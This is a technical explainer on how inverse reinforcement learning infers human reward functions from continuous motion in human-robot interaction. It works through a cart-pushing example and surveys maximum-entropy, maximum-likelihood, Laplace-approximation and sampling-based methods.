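# How inverse reinforcement learning recovers human reward functions in continuous human-robot interaction

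## Inferring what a person wants from how they move

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what someone is trying to achieve from how they act. The methods take a record of behaviour, such as the path a pedestrian takes across a road or the forces a worker puts on a robot arm, and return a reward function, which is a rule that scores states and actions. They assume that the person acts so as to make the total score high. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward that a designer supplies, and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Roboticists care about the inverse problem partly because people can often show what they want more easily than they can write it as a formula, and partly because a robot that shares a room or a road with people has to anticipate where they will go next.

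### The inverse problem

Most of the field describes behaviour with a Markov decision process. At every step the world is in some state, which includes everything that affects what happens next. For a person crossing a room, the state includes their position and velocity and the positions of the furniture. The person then takes an action, such as changing direction. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory that the person produced.

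The reward function attaches a score to each state and action, and the person's total is the sum along the trajectory, often with a discount on later steps. Researchers usually build the reward from features, which are measurable quantities such as distance to the goal or effort, and give each feature a weight:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Here s is the state, a the action, each φ a feature and each w its weight. Once someone has chosen the features, only a short list of weights has to be learned instead of a whole function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which researchers recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

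In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot is given the possible states and actions and the dynamics, but not the reward. It also has a set of demonstrations, which it observes perfectly in the classical version. Its task is to find the reward that best explains them. This is difficult mainly because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the methods differ largely in how they choose among them.

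Kalman (1964) studied this problem in control theory before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, he sought all the performance indices (the control engineer's counterpart of rewards) that would make a given control law optimal, and solved the problem for linear systems with quadratic costs and one control variable. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, brought the problem to machine learning as a way to model human and animal behaviour that is hard to specify by hand. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. They also derived three algorithms, the last of which needs only a finite set of observed trajectories instead of the whole policy.

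### A person pushes a cart

A very small case shows most of the machinery. A cart stands at 0 on a line and there is a mark at 1. The person gives the cart one push, which moves it by u, and that is the end of the episode. Two features matter to the person: the squared distance left between the cart and the mark, and the squared size of the push, which stands for effort. The reward is

r(u) = −θ(u − 1)² − u²

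The weight on effort is fixed at 1 to set the scale, and θ is the weight on reaching the mark. The ground-truth reward, which generates the behaviour, has θ = 3. The robot is given the formula but not the value of θ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best push, u = θ/(1 + θ), which is 0.75 when θ = 3. The person deliberately stops short of the mark because the effort of pushing the last quarter outweighs the benefit of getting closer. The reward is −0.75 at 0.75 and −1 at the mark. Rearranging the formula to θ = u/(1 − u) solves the inverse problem, so a robot that sees a push of 0.75 and assumes it is the best one infers that θ is 3.

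### Why not just copy the push?

A simpler robot could learn to push by 0.75 without inferring θ. This approach, called behaviour cloning, fits a policy directly to the recorded states and actions. It works perfectly for the cart until something changes. If the mark moves to 2, the person, with the same θ, would push by 1.5 and score −3, while the copied push of 0.75 scores −5.25. If a heavier load doubles the penalty on effort, the person's best push falls to 0.6. A robot that has inferred θ gets both cases right without a new demonstration, provided it knows about the change.

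Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* with a robot that has to drive across a city quickly and has a few example routes from a person. A cloned policy might include a right turn at a particular intersection, but it offers little guidance at intersections the person never visited. A robot that infers the reward could learn that the person prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, then plan its own routes. They also explain that small errors in a cloned policy add up as the robot moves, so it drifts into states that the demonstrations hardly cover, where its next errors are likely to be larger.

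Arora and Doshi also argue, crediting Russell, that a reward transfers better than a policy. A slight change in the dynamics, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward remains valid. This matters even more when the person and the robot have different bodies. A wheeled robot cannot copy a person's footsteps, but it can still use a reward for arriving on time.

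Economists reached much the same position. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the copying approach to statistical models that summarise behaviour without any claim about preferences. Their example is Denmark's very high tax on new cars, which had varied so little that economists could not predict the effect of a lower tax from past behaviour alone. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences and computed how the same people would respond to other tax rates. Rawat and Rust also cite a Google Maps project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24%. This is good evidence that inferred rewards can be useful at scale, although choosing among roads is a much more discrete problem than moving through a room.

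A programmer could also write the reward by hand. For a car merging onto a freeway, Arora and Doshi suggest +1 for an action that reduces the speed difference with the nearest car close to the junction, and −1 for one that increases it. This reward covers speed matching but not the gaps in front and behind, so the programmer has to add terms and balance them against each other, which may take a long time. Writing a reward is harder when the task involves physical contact. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025) describes designing a comprehensive reward for high-dimensional physical interaction as laborious and in many cases infeasible.

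Copying is still simple and often effective, and Gammelli and colleagues describe ways to limit the drift, such as letting the robot act and then asking the person what they would have done in the states it reached. If the robot will only meet situations close to the demonstrated ones, inferring a reward adds computation and an extra assumption (that the person is maximising a reward of roughly the form the model uses) for little gain. Inference is more useful when situations change, as they often do when people move around the robot.

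### What changes in continuous space

Introductory examples tend to put the person on a grid with four possible moves, so a program can list every move and, for a short episode, every trajectory. The person can push the cart by 0.75, 0.7501 or any amount in between, so there are infinitely many possible actions even for a single step, and no program can list them. Sums over alternatives therefore become integrals, and for a long movement each integral runs over whole trajectories.

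The obvious remedy, laying a fine grid over the space, quickly takes a lot of computation because N grid points in each of d dimensions make N^d states (Rawat and Rust). A person and a robot on a flat floor, each with two coordinates of position and two of velocity, need eight dimensions. Ten points in each dimension make 100 million states, and that grid is still very coarse for a room. Inference also has to compute the best behaviour repeatedly for different candidate rewards. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) addresses large continuous domains where computing even one full policy is impractical.

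Continuity also helps because smooth rewards have derivatives, so one line of calculus gave the cart's best push without a search.

### Watching, pushing and sharing a space

What the robot can infer depends on how it interacts with the person. In the simplest setting, the robot only watches the person drive, walk or move an object, and has no effect on what they do. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a demonstration as a choice that the person makes, mostly without thinking of it as one, from all the trajectories they could have produced. The chosen trajectory is evidence about the reward because the person passed over the others. The robot has to guess what those alternatives were. If its guess includes movements the person could not actually make, it will mistake a limitation for a preference.

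In a second setting, the person corrects the robot by pushing it while it moves. The alternatives are now the other pushes the person could have given, including no push. To learn from the push, the robot has to convert it into a trajectory. Jeon and colleagues describe a common method, in which the robot smoothly bends its planned trajectory to pass through the point the person pushed it to, and treats the result as the trajectory the person preferred. They illustrate how corrections differ from demonstrations with a small world that contains a rug and a goal. A demonstration that goes around the rug and ends at the goal is evidence about both, but a correction that moves the robot off the rug is evidence only about the rug, because every corrected trajectory ends at the goal anyway.

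The third setting is a shared space in which the person has goals of their own. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle and a pedestrian who meet at an intersection on the way to different places. The vehicle has to yield for safety but also has to reach its destination, so the two rewards overlap without being the same. The standard model is a Markov game, a decision process in which two or more agents act, each with its own reward, and the next state depends on all of their actions. Traffic falls between games in which both agents share a single reward, as when a robot opens doors for a person trying to get through a maze, and games in which one agent's gain is the other's loss.

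When a person and a robot share a space, the person's movements can depend on what the robot does. A pedestrian who slows down near a self-driving car may be in no hurry, or may have seen the car coming too fast. The car cannot distinguish between these explanations using the pedestrian's motion alone, so it must also account for its own driving.

### The noisily rational model

So far the cart pusher has always chosen the best push, but real people don't. Suppose the robot sees a push of 0.75 and then one of 0.6. Solving the formula for θ gives 3 for the first push and 1.5 for the second, as if the person had changed their mind. A push of 1.1 is a bigger problem. Wherever a best push exists, it equals θ/(1 + θ), which is always below 1, so a robot that assumes every push is the best one can't infer any reward from a push of 1.1.

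The usual repair is to assume that better behaviour is more likely, without being certain. Under the noisily rational model, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward:

p(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / ∫ exp(β R(ξ′)) dξ′

ξ is the trajectory, R(ξ) is its total reward and β is the rationality coefficient. The integral in the denominator is the normaliser, or partition function, which runs over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. With a finite list of options, it is a sum. Only differences in reward affect how likely one trajectory is relative to another, so a trajectory whose reward is higher by d is exp(βd) times as likely.

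*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to Luce's axiom of choice in mathematical psychology. Under this axiom, the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. Setting desirability equal to the exponential of reward gives the model above. Luce had distinct options in mind, so applying the rule to a continuum of similar trajectories extends it beyond that case, and people do depart from its predictions.

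The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At zero the person picks at random, and as β grows without bound, all the probability moves to the optimal actions (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022). Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for the values in between. They assume only that the person settles for good enough, so that their choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average. The distribution that adds no further assumptions (the one with maximum entropy) is then exactly the noisily rational one, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

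The randomness in a person's choices may come from influences the observer cannot see rather than from error. In the economists' version of the model, which Rawat and Rust describe, the person chooses perfectly given those influences, and a suitable distribution for them produces the same exponential formula. A robot would predict the same choices under either interpretation, but the two differ on whether an occasional odd push was a mistake or had a reason.

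The model is still commonly used. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies it to an agent that is still finding out what it likes. In this setting, β accounts only for the agent's failure to optimise. To account for the learning, the paper separately assumes that the agent's estimate of the reward gets closer to the truth over time.

For the cart the normaliser is easy. Set β = 1 and complete the square:

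r(u) = −(1 + θ)(u − θ/(1 + θ))² − θ/(1 + θ)

The last term does not depend on u, so it cancels against the normaliser. This leaves a Gaussian distribution with mean θ/(1 + θ) and variance 1/(2(1 + θ)). With θ = 3, the mean is 0.75 and the variance is 0.125, a standard deviation of about 0.35.

| Push u | Distance term | Effort term | Reward | Likelihood relative to the best push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
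| 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 | −0.56 | −0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.78 |
| 1.25 | −0.19 | −1.56 | −1.75 | 0.37 |

About 24% of this person's pushes overshoot the mark, so the robot can now interpret a push of 1.1. A higher rationality coefficient β reduces the variance, which is 1/(2β(1 + θ)), without changing the mean. At β = 4 the standard deviation halves and only about 8% of pushes overshoot. The weight θ affects both the mean and the variance, so at the same β someone who cares more about the mark pushes further and more consistently. At β = 1, a person with θ = 1 pushes by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

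## Maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood inference

The noisily rational model gives the probability of each push once θ is known, but the robot has to infer θ from the pushes. Maximum-entropy inference starts from the average features of the demonstrations and derives the noisily rational formula. Maximum-likelihood inference assumes the formula and looks for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. The two methods give the same answer on many problems, including the cart.

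### Matching the demonstrated features

For each feature φₖ, let fₖ(ξ) be its total along a trajectory ξ, and let f̃ₖ be the average of that total over the person's demonstrations. Maximum-entropy inference requires the robot's model of the person to reproduce these averages:

E[fₖ(ξ)] = f̃ₖ for every feature k

The requirement comes from 2004 work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain why it is sensible in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected reward depends on behaviour only through the expected feature totals. Behaviour that matches the person's totals therefore earns the same expected reward as the person's, whatever the true weights are.

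Matching the averages does not determine a single model, though. The cart pusher with θ = 3 has an average squared distance from the mark of 0.1875 and an average squared push of 0.6875. Alternating between pushes of about 0.40 and 1.10 would produce the same two averages, as would infinitely many other patterns. The weights are ambiguous too. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a reward of zero everywhere would make the demonstrations optimal.

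### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues resolved the ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −∫ p(ξ) log p(ξ) dξ

The principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that match the feature averages. The alternating pattern has much lower entropy. It rules out a push of 0.75, although nothing in the averages justifies doing so.

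Lagrange multipliers turn the principle into a formula. Attach a multiplier wₖ to each feature requirement and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities integrate to one, then maximise

−∫ p log p dξ + Σₖ wₖ(∫ p fₖ dξ − f̃ₖ) + μ(∫ p dξ − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to p(ξ) is zero for every trajectory:

−log p(ξ) − 1 + Σₖ wₖfₖ(ξ) + μ = 0

Solving for p(ξ) gives

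p(ξ) = exp(Σₖ wₖfₖ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the normaliser, and the formula is the noisily rational model with the multipliers as reward weights. These weights absorb the rationality coefficient β, because doubling β and halving every weight leaves the distribution unchanged. For the cart, the highest-entropy distribution that matches both averages is the Gaussian found earlier, with multipliers of 3 for distance and 1 for effort.

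Maximum-entropy prediction can also be justified as cautious. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, prove that a closely related distribution minimises the worst-case log-loss over all patterns of behaviour with the same average features. Log-loss is a penalty that grows as the predictor gives less probability to what actually happens. This is a good reason to predict with this distribution when the robot has only the averages, but it doesn't show whether people choose this way.

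When actions are continuous, how spread out a distribution is depends on the coordinates used to describe them. For example, a distribution that is even over the length of a push is uneven over the square of that length. The designer's choice of coordinates is therefore a small assumption about how people choose between actions with equal reward.

### Fitting the weights

The exponential form still contains unknown weights. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

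L(w) = Σₖ wₖf̃ₖ − log Z(w)

Differentiating log Z(w) with respect to wₖ gives the expected value of fₖ under the current weights, so

∂L/∂wₖ = f̃ₖ − E[fₖ]

The gradient of L is the demonstrated features minus the expected ones. If the person collects more of a feature than the model predicts, gradient ascent increases that feature's weight. The fit stops when the expected features match the demonstrated ones, so maximising the likelihood also satisfies the matching requirement. L is concave in the weights, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Calculating the expected features takes the most computation, and the robot has to approximate them for long continuous movements.

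For the cart, assume again that the robot knows that β = 1 and that the weight on effort is 1. Only θ is left to fit, and only the distance feature has to match. The fit solves

average of (u − 1)² = 1/(2(1 + θ)) + 1/(1 + θ)²

The first term on the right is the variance of the pushes, and the second is the squared distance by which the person deliberately stops short. Since the feature is the negative squared distance, the gradient equals the expected squared distance minus the demonstrated squared distance.

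| θ | Expected squared distance | Gradient with unlimited pushes | Gradient with one push of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | +0.313 | +0.438 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 5 | 0.111 | −0.076 | +0.049 |
| 8.66 | 0.063 | −0.125 | 0 |

With unlimited data, the demonstrated average is 0.1875 and the fit returns θ = 3. Convergence is fairly slow, since the standard error is roughly 4/√n for n pushes, or about 0.4 after 100 pushes.

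A single demonstration exactly at the optimum produces an overestimate of θ under the noisy model. A push of 0.75 leaves a squared distance of 0.0625, for which the equation gives θ ≈ 8.66, almost three times the true value. The robot that assumed perfect choice correctly inferred 3 from the same push. Under the noisy model, someone with θ = 3 typically misses their best push by about 0.35, and with β fixed, only a higher θ makes such misses rarer. A robot using this model therefore interprets the lack of error as strong motivation. It also predicts an average push of 0.90, further than the 0.75 it has seen.

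Other pushes can cause the same problem. About two in three single pushes by this person would give an estimate above 3, and a push that landed exactly on the mark would make the estimate infinite. If the robot tried to fit the effort weight as well, a single push of 0.75 would make both estimates grow without bound, although their ratio would stay at the correct 3 to 1.

In their 2010 proof, Ziebart and colleagues assume that the fitted distribution gives every action some probability. This assumption fails when matching the data requires putting all the probability on a single point. For such cases, they suggest letting the features match within a small tolerance, which amounts to penalizing large weights. A prior over rewards can also supply this penalty.

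### When the outcome is partly luck

The cart always moves by exactly the amount of the push, but when outcomes are random, the entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts, one from the person's choices and one from the world's randomness. Maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the second part "bonus entropy".

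In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled random outcomes with an approximation that multiplies the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by the probability of its transitions. They assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer give an example of what can go wrong when the effect is large. A person can take a long, certain path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, so a sensible person would not take it.

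Suppose there is no discounting and no other reward. The approximation gives the safe trajectory a weight of e¹, the lucky shortcut ½e¹ and the unlucky one ½e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. After normalising, the person takes the shortcut one time in three and almost always gets lucky. With enough discounting of later rewards, the shortcut becomes more likely than the safe route. No policy could produce this distribution, because the person chooses whether to take the shortcut but doesn't control how it ends. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) states that, in general, the highest-entropy distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the true dynamics.

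When a robot fits this model to someone who always takes the longer route and never gambles, it can match that behavior only by distorting the weights.

The 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues replaced the entropy of the trajectory with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices, given what they know when they make each one:

H = E[−Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The dynamics stay fixed and only the policy π can vary. The features must still match, and the same method of multipliers now gives a policy instead of a distribution over whole trajectories:

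Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log ∫ exp Q(s, a) da

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, V is the value of being in state s, and s′ is the next state. The robot starts at the last step, where Q equals the reward, and works backwards. Ordinary planning would set V to the largest Q, but the logarithm here is a softened maximum, so the resulting policy is called soft-optimal.

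The important change is that the first line takes a plain average over next states. For the shortcut, this average is −49.5, and the probability of taking the shortcut falls to about e⁻⁵⁰. The older approximation in effect uses log E[exp V(s′)], which is 0.31 for the same gamble. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes this kind of optimism as an agent's assumption that it can partly influence the dynamics. The two calculations agree when outcomes are certain, so the cart does not need the causal version, but a model of a person walking among other people usually does.

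The causal version also suits continuous control. When the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and the reward is quadratic, the recursion can be solved exactly, and the cart is a one-step case of this. Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately imperfect hovering demonstrations of 100 steps each. Under the true cost, the controller derived from the inferred reward did at least as well as the demonstrations. A rival method, which searches for a reward that makes the demonstrations clearly optimal, did poorly because no such reward existed. The test favoured the causal method, since the demonstrator was itself a noisy controller with a quadratic cost.

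### The maximum-likelihood route

Maximum-likelihood inference skips the argument about entropy. It assumes that the person follows a softmax policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp Q(s, a), and chooses the weights θ that maximise the probability of the recorded actions:

L(θ) = Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

Every candidate reward implies its own Q and so its own policy, which means that fitting the reward involves a planning problem. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) prove in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that when the reward is linear in its features and the policy is soft-optimal, the maximum-likelihood problem is the dual of the causal maximum-entropy problem. The weights that maximise the likelihood are the multipliers that enforce feature matching. According to Rawat and Rust, the causal maximum-entropy model is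 nearly identical to one that economists had been estimating by maximum likelihood since the late 1980s.

The likelihood view is more flexible about the form of the reward. Zeng and colleagues show that for any differentiable reward, including a neural network, the gradient is

E_person[Σₜ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_model[Σₜ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)]

(leaving out discounting). For a linear reward, ∇r is the list of features, so this reduces to the earlier formula. For a neural network reward, the likelihood need not be concave, so the fit may stop at a local solution. Gleave and Toyer add that the entropy argument no longer applies, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

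Even with a linear reward, feature matching and maximum likelihood can disagree when outcomes are random and demonstrations are few. Suppose the cart's wheels sometimes slip, and in the only demonstration a lucky slip carries it exactly to the mark. The demonstrated distance is zero, so strict feature matching increases θ without limit. The likelihood of the action depends on the push, so the slip does not affect it. Gleave and Toyer's proof that the two methods are equivalent relies on the recorded transitions following the true dynamics, which holds only approximately in a small sample. For a robot learning from a handful of demonstrations in a crowded room, maximizing the likelihood of the actions seems safer.

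### Softmax over which values?

Many papers that use the name "maximum likelihood" assume a different softmax policy. They compute Q as if the person will act perfectly after the current step, and add noise only to the current choice. Rawat and Rust call these values "hard", whereas the "soft" values above also account for noise in the person's later choices. The cart example has only one step, so its hard and soft values are the same.

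The hard and soft versions make different predictions when there are several steps. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch before they fork. The hard version splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The soft version gives each route a third. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues object on more practical grounds that the hard version's likelihood is not concave even for linear rewards, so fitting can stop at a local optimum.

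The 2008 paper compared the two on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the hard softmax and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Learning the drivers' preferences gained about five percentage points, and the choice of softmax added only 1.5. The study measured prediction on a road network with known, deterministic transitions. It could not check whether either method had recovered the drivers' true weights, because those were unknown.

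Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early test of the hard version with a known reward. They compared it with policy matching, which minimises the squared difference between predicted and observed action probabilities, and with MWAL, a game-theoretic method that matches features. They did not test maximum entropy. All three methods did well on two small grid worlds when they used full derivatives. The harder task was to sail a boat across a grid in shifting wind, with 5,120 demonstrations.

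The demonstrator's reward in the sailing task was −11.76. Maximum likelihood equalled it under all three ways of computing the derivatives. Policy matching scored between −416 and −2,035, and MWAL between −395 and −16,814. The gaps look so large partly because the true weight on sailing into the wind was −100,000, while the other five lay between −1 and −4, so a few wrong moves could lower a score sharply. In its best run, policy matching scored −416 even though it chose the demonstrator's action in 93.9% of states, the same share as one of the maximum-likelihood runs.

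## Making the computation feasible in continuous spaces

The normaliser and the expected features have exact formulas for the cart, but few real movements have the linear dynamics and quadratic reward that make such formulas possible.

A robot arm with seven joints that receives new motor torques 20 times a second goes through 100 steps in a five-second movement. The normaliser is then an integral over 700 torques, and a grid with ten levels for each would have 10⁷⁰⁰ points. Working backwards one step at a time avoids listing whole trajectories, but it needs a value for every state. With ten levels for each of the seven joint angles and seven velocities, there are 10¹⁴ states.

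Practical methods approximate the full integral by leaving out some of the alternatives. They differ mostly in which alternatives they leave out, and this affects the reward they recover.

### Approximating the reward near the demonstration

The method that Levine and Koltun published in 2012 considers only small changes to what the person did. It needs demonstrations that include the actions, a known deterministic model of the dynamics, and features with derivatives. Write u for the whole sequence of demonstrated actions and ũ for an alternative sequence. Levine and Koltun expand the total reward to second order around u:

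R(ũ) ≈ R(u) + (ũ − u)ᵀg + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

Here g is the gradient of the total reward at the demonstration, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the reward curves. The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian curve. If the reward curves downwards in every direction, the integral has a known formula:

∫ exp R(ũ) dũ ≈ exp(R(u) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g) (2π)^(d/2) |−H|^(−1/2)

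where d is the number of action values in the movement and |−H| is a determinant. Dividing exp R(u) by this integral and taking logarithms gives the approximate log-likelihood:

log p(u) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. The first term is zero when the demonstration sits exactly on a peak of the reward and becomes more negative as the slope there increases. The second term is larger for sharper peaks. Maximising the sum therefore finds weights that put the demonstration at or near the top of a sharp peak, and it requires no planning.

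The approximation is exact for the cart because its reward is already quadratic. The gradient is 2θ − 2(1 + θ)u and the Hessian is −2(1 + θ). For a single push of 0.75, θ = 3 makes the gradient zero and gives a log-likelihood of 0.12. At θ = 8.66, the nonzero gradient lowers the log-likelihood by 0.21, but the sharper peak raises it by 0.44, bringing it to 0.35. The method therefore overestimates θ from one perfect push, as exact maximum likelihood does.

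The expansion covers only movements close to the demonstration, so the person's movement needs to be only locally optimal. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a slower route than necessary. A method that compares whole routes would have to account for the driver not taking the faster one, perhaps by inferring a dislike of something along it. The local method compares the driver's route only with small variations on it, so it does not need to infer such a dislike. However, when a driver has picked the best route, the method does not use the evidence in that choice.

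A candidate reward may also put the demonstration in a valley, where small changes to the movement increase the reward. The quadratic then curves upwards in at least one direction, so the integral is infinite and the formula cannot be used. A good final reward avoids this, but the optimiser may have no valid reward to start from. Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that, at each demonstration, has no slope and curves downwards equally in all directions. They double its weight until every demonstration lies on a peak, then gradually reduce it to zero as they fit the real features.

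The main test of the local method with a known reward used a simulated arm and a point moving on a plane. Ordinary maximum-entropy inference on a grid became intractable once the arm had more than two links, while the local method kept learning good rewards as the arm gained links. When the demonstrations on the plane were only locally optimal, the grid method failed to converge to the correct behaviour, but the local method succeeded.

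The method also learned rewards for three driving styles from people using a simulator. With the aggressive reward, the car averaged 158.1 km/h and spent 12.5 seconds close in front of other cars, compared with 158.2 km/h and 16.7 seconds in held-out human drives. The tailgating reward matched speed less closely, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with 115.3 for the human drives. These figures compare only behaviour, because the human drivers' true rewards were unknown.

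The method handles continuous actions naturally, but Levine and Koltun do not prove that the fit converges to the maximum likelihood or to the true reward. The method is also poorly suited to discontinuous features, such as one that switches on when a hand touches the robot.

### Sampling the alternatives

A quadratic can be a bad description of a complicated reward, even close to the demonstration. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, draw sample trajectories from the noisily rational model instead. They start with some sequence of actions and repeatedly move it uphill in reward while adding random noise:

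u ← u + (δ²/2)∇R(u) + δz

δ is the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. This procedure, called Langevin sampling, still requires known dynamics, because the gradient has to pass through them. After 64 such steps, they compare the features of the samples with those of the demonstrations and adjust the reward. A short run tends to stay near its starting point, so it can miss a very different movement that is just as good. To reduce this problem, they train a separate network to propose better starting points.

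They also offer a version without the noise, which finds the best trajectory under the current reward and matches its features to the demonstrated average. This is convenient when a car already has a good trajectory optimiser, but it can bias the reward. For the cart, with unlimited pushes and the effort weight fixed at 1, the noise-free version solves 1/(1 + θ)² = 0.1875 and returns θ = 1.31 instead of 3. The person's random misses increase the average squared distance from the mark, and a model without randomness can match that distance only with a lower θ, which implies that the person cares less about reaching the mark.

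If the robot does not know its dynamics, it can gather alternatives by trying them. In guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, introduced, the robot runs a controller that produces trajectories with probability q(ξ). The robot then estimates the normaliser by importance sampling, a technique that divides by q to correct for how often each trajectory comes up. Written with rewards instead of costs, the loss is

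loss(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ R_θ(ξᵢ) + log[(1/M) Σⱼ exp(R_θ(ξⱼ)) / q(ξⱼ)]

The first sum runs over the N demonstrations and the second over the M sampled trajectories. Lowering the loss raises the reward of the demonstrations relative to the alternatives the robot has tried. R_θ can be a neural network.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of q. Suppose the robot estimates the cart's normaliser for θ = 3 by drawing pushes evenly between −5 and 5. About one push in seven lands within two standard deviations of the best one, which is enough for a usable estimate. But for a movement of 100 independent pushes, all of them would land in that range only about once in 10⁸⁵ attempts, so almost every sample would be useless. The ideal q is the noisily rational distribution itself, because the ratio inside the second sum is then the same for every sample (0.42 for the cart) and a single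 sample gives the exact normaliser.

The robot can't start with this ideal distribution because it depends on the unknown reward. Finn and colleagues therefore improve the controller and the reward together:

1. Start with a random controller, or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run it on the robot and add the resulting trajectories to the samples.
3. Update the reward by following the gradient of the loss.
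4. Improve the controller slightly under the new reward, keeping some randomness, and return to step 2.

The method produces a reward and a controller that performs the task. It fails when no sample lies near the demonstrations, because the reward can then rise there without affecting the estimated normaliser, and the loss falls without limit. Finn and colleagues report that this often happened with small batches until they added the demonstrations to the samples.

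Finn and colleagues do not prove that their method converges, but they tested it on a problem with a known answer. From 40 demonstrations of a simulated point moving to a target, the method recovered roughly the right mean and spread of the movements. When they left out the importance weights, it overestimated the spread. When they removed the controller's incentive for randomness, the spread fell to zero. Either omission would bias an estimate of how strongly a person cares about a goal, because under the noisily rational model that estimate depends partly on the spread.

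The researchers then taught a PR2 research robot two tasks by guiding its arm by hand. On the first, placing a dish in a rack, guided cost learning succeeded every time, while an earlier method with a fixed sampling distribution always failed. On the second, pouring almonds into a cup, guided cost learning scored 84.7% and the earlier method 10%. The robot achieved the 84.7% with a controller it had trained together with the reward at the new cup positions. When it kept the learned reward but used it to train a new controller from scratch, it scored 34%.

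The learned reward explained the demonstrations and behavior close to them but gave poor guidance elsewhere, which weakens the usual argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the controller and discarding the reward in such cases. That may be fine for a task like pouring almonds, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to learn what the person wants.

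### Planning only a few steps ahead

*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) also reduces the computation, by matching the person's behaviour over short windows rather than whole movements. From the current state, the robot samples many short action sequences in a simulator and gives the most weight to those with high reward. It compares them with the next stretch of the demonstrations and updates the reward. It then carries out the first action of its plan, moves the window forward by one step and repeats.

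The only demonstration data the method needs is the states the person visited, which is useful when a camera can record someone's path but not the forces they apply. It also needs a simulator that can restart from any of those states. The paper assumes that the person's errors are Gaussian noise added to their intended actions, and that the reward consists of a term for states and a quadratic penalty on effort. The method outperformed several leading algorithms in most comparisons on tasks that included a simulated four-legged robot with 111 state dimensions.

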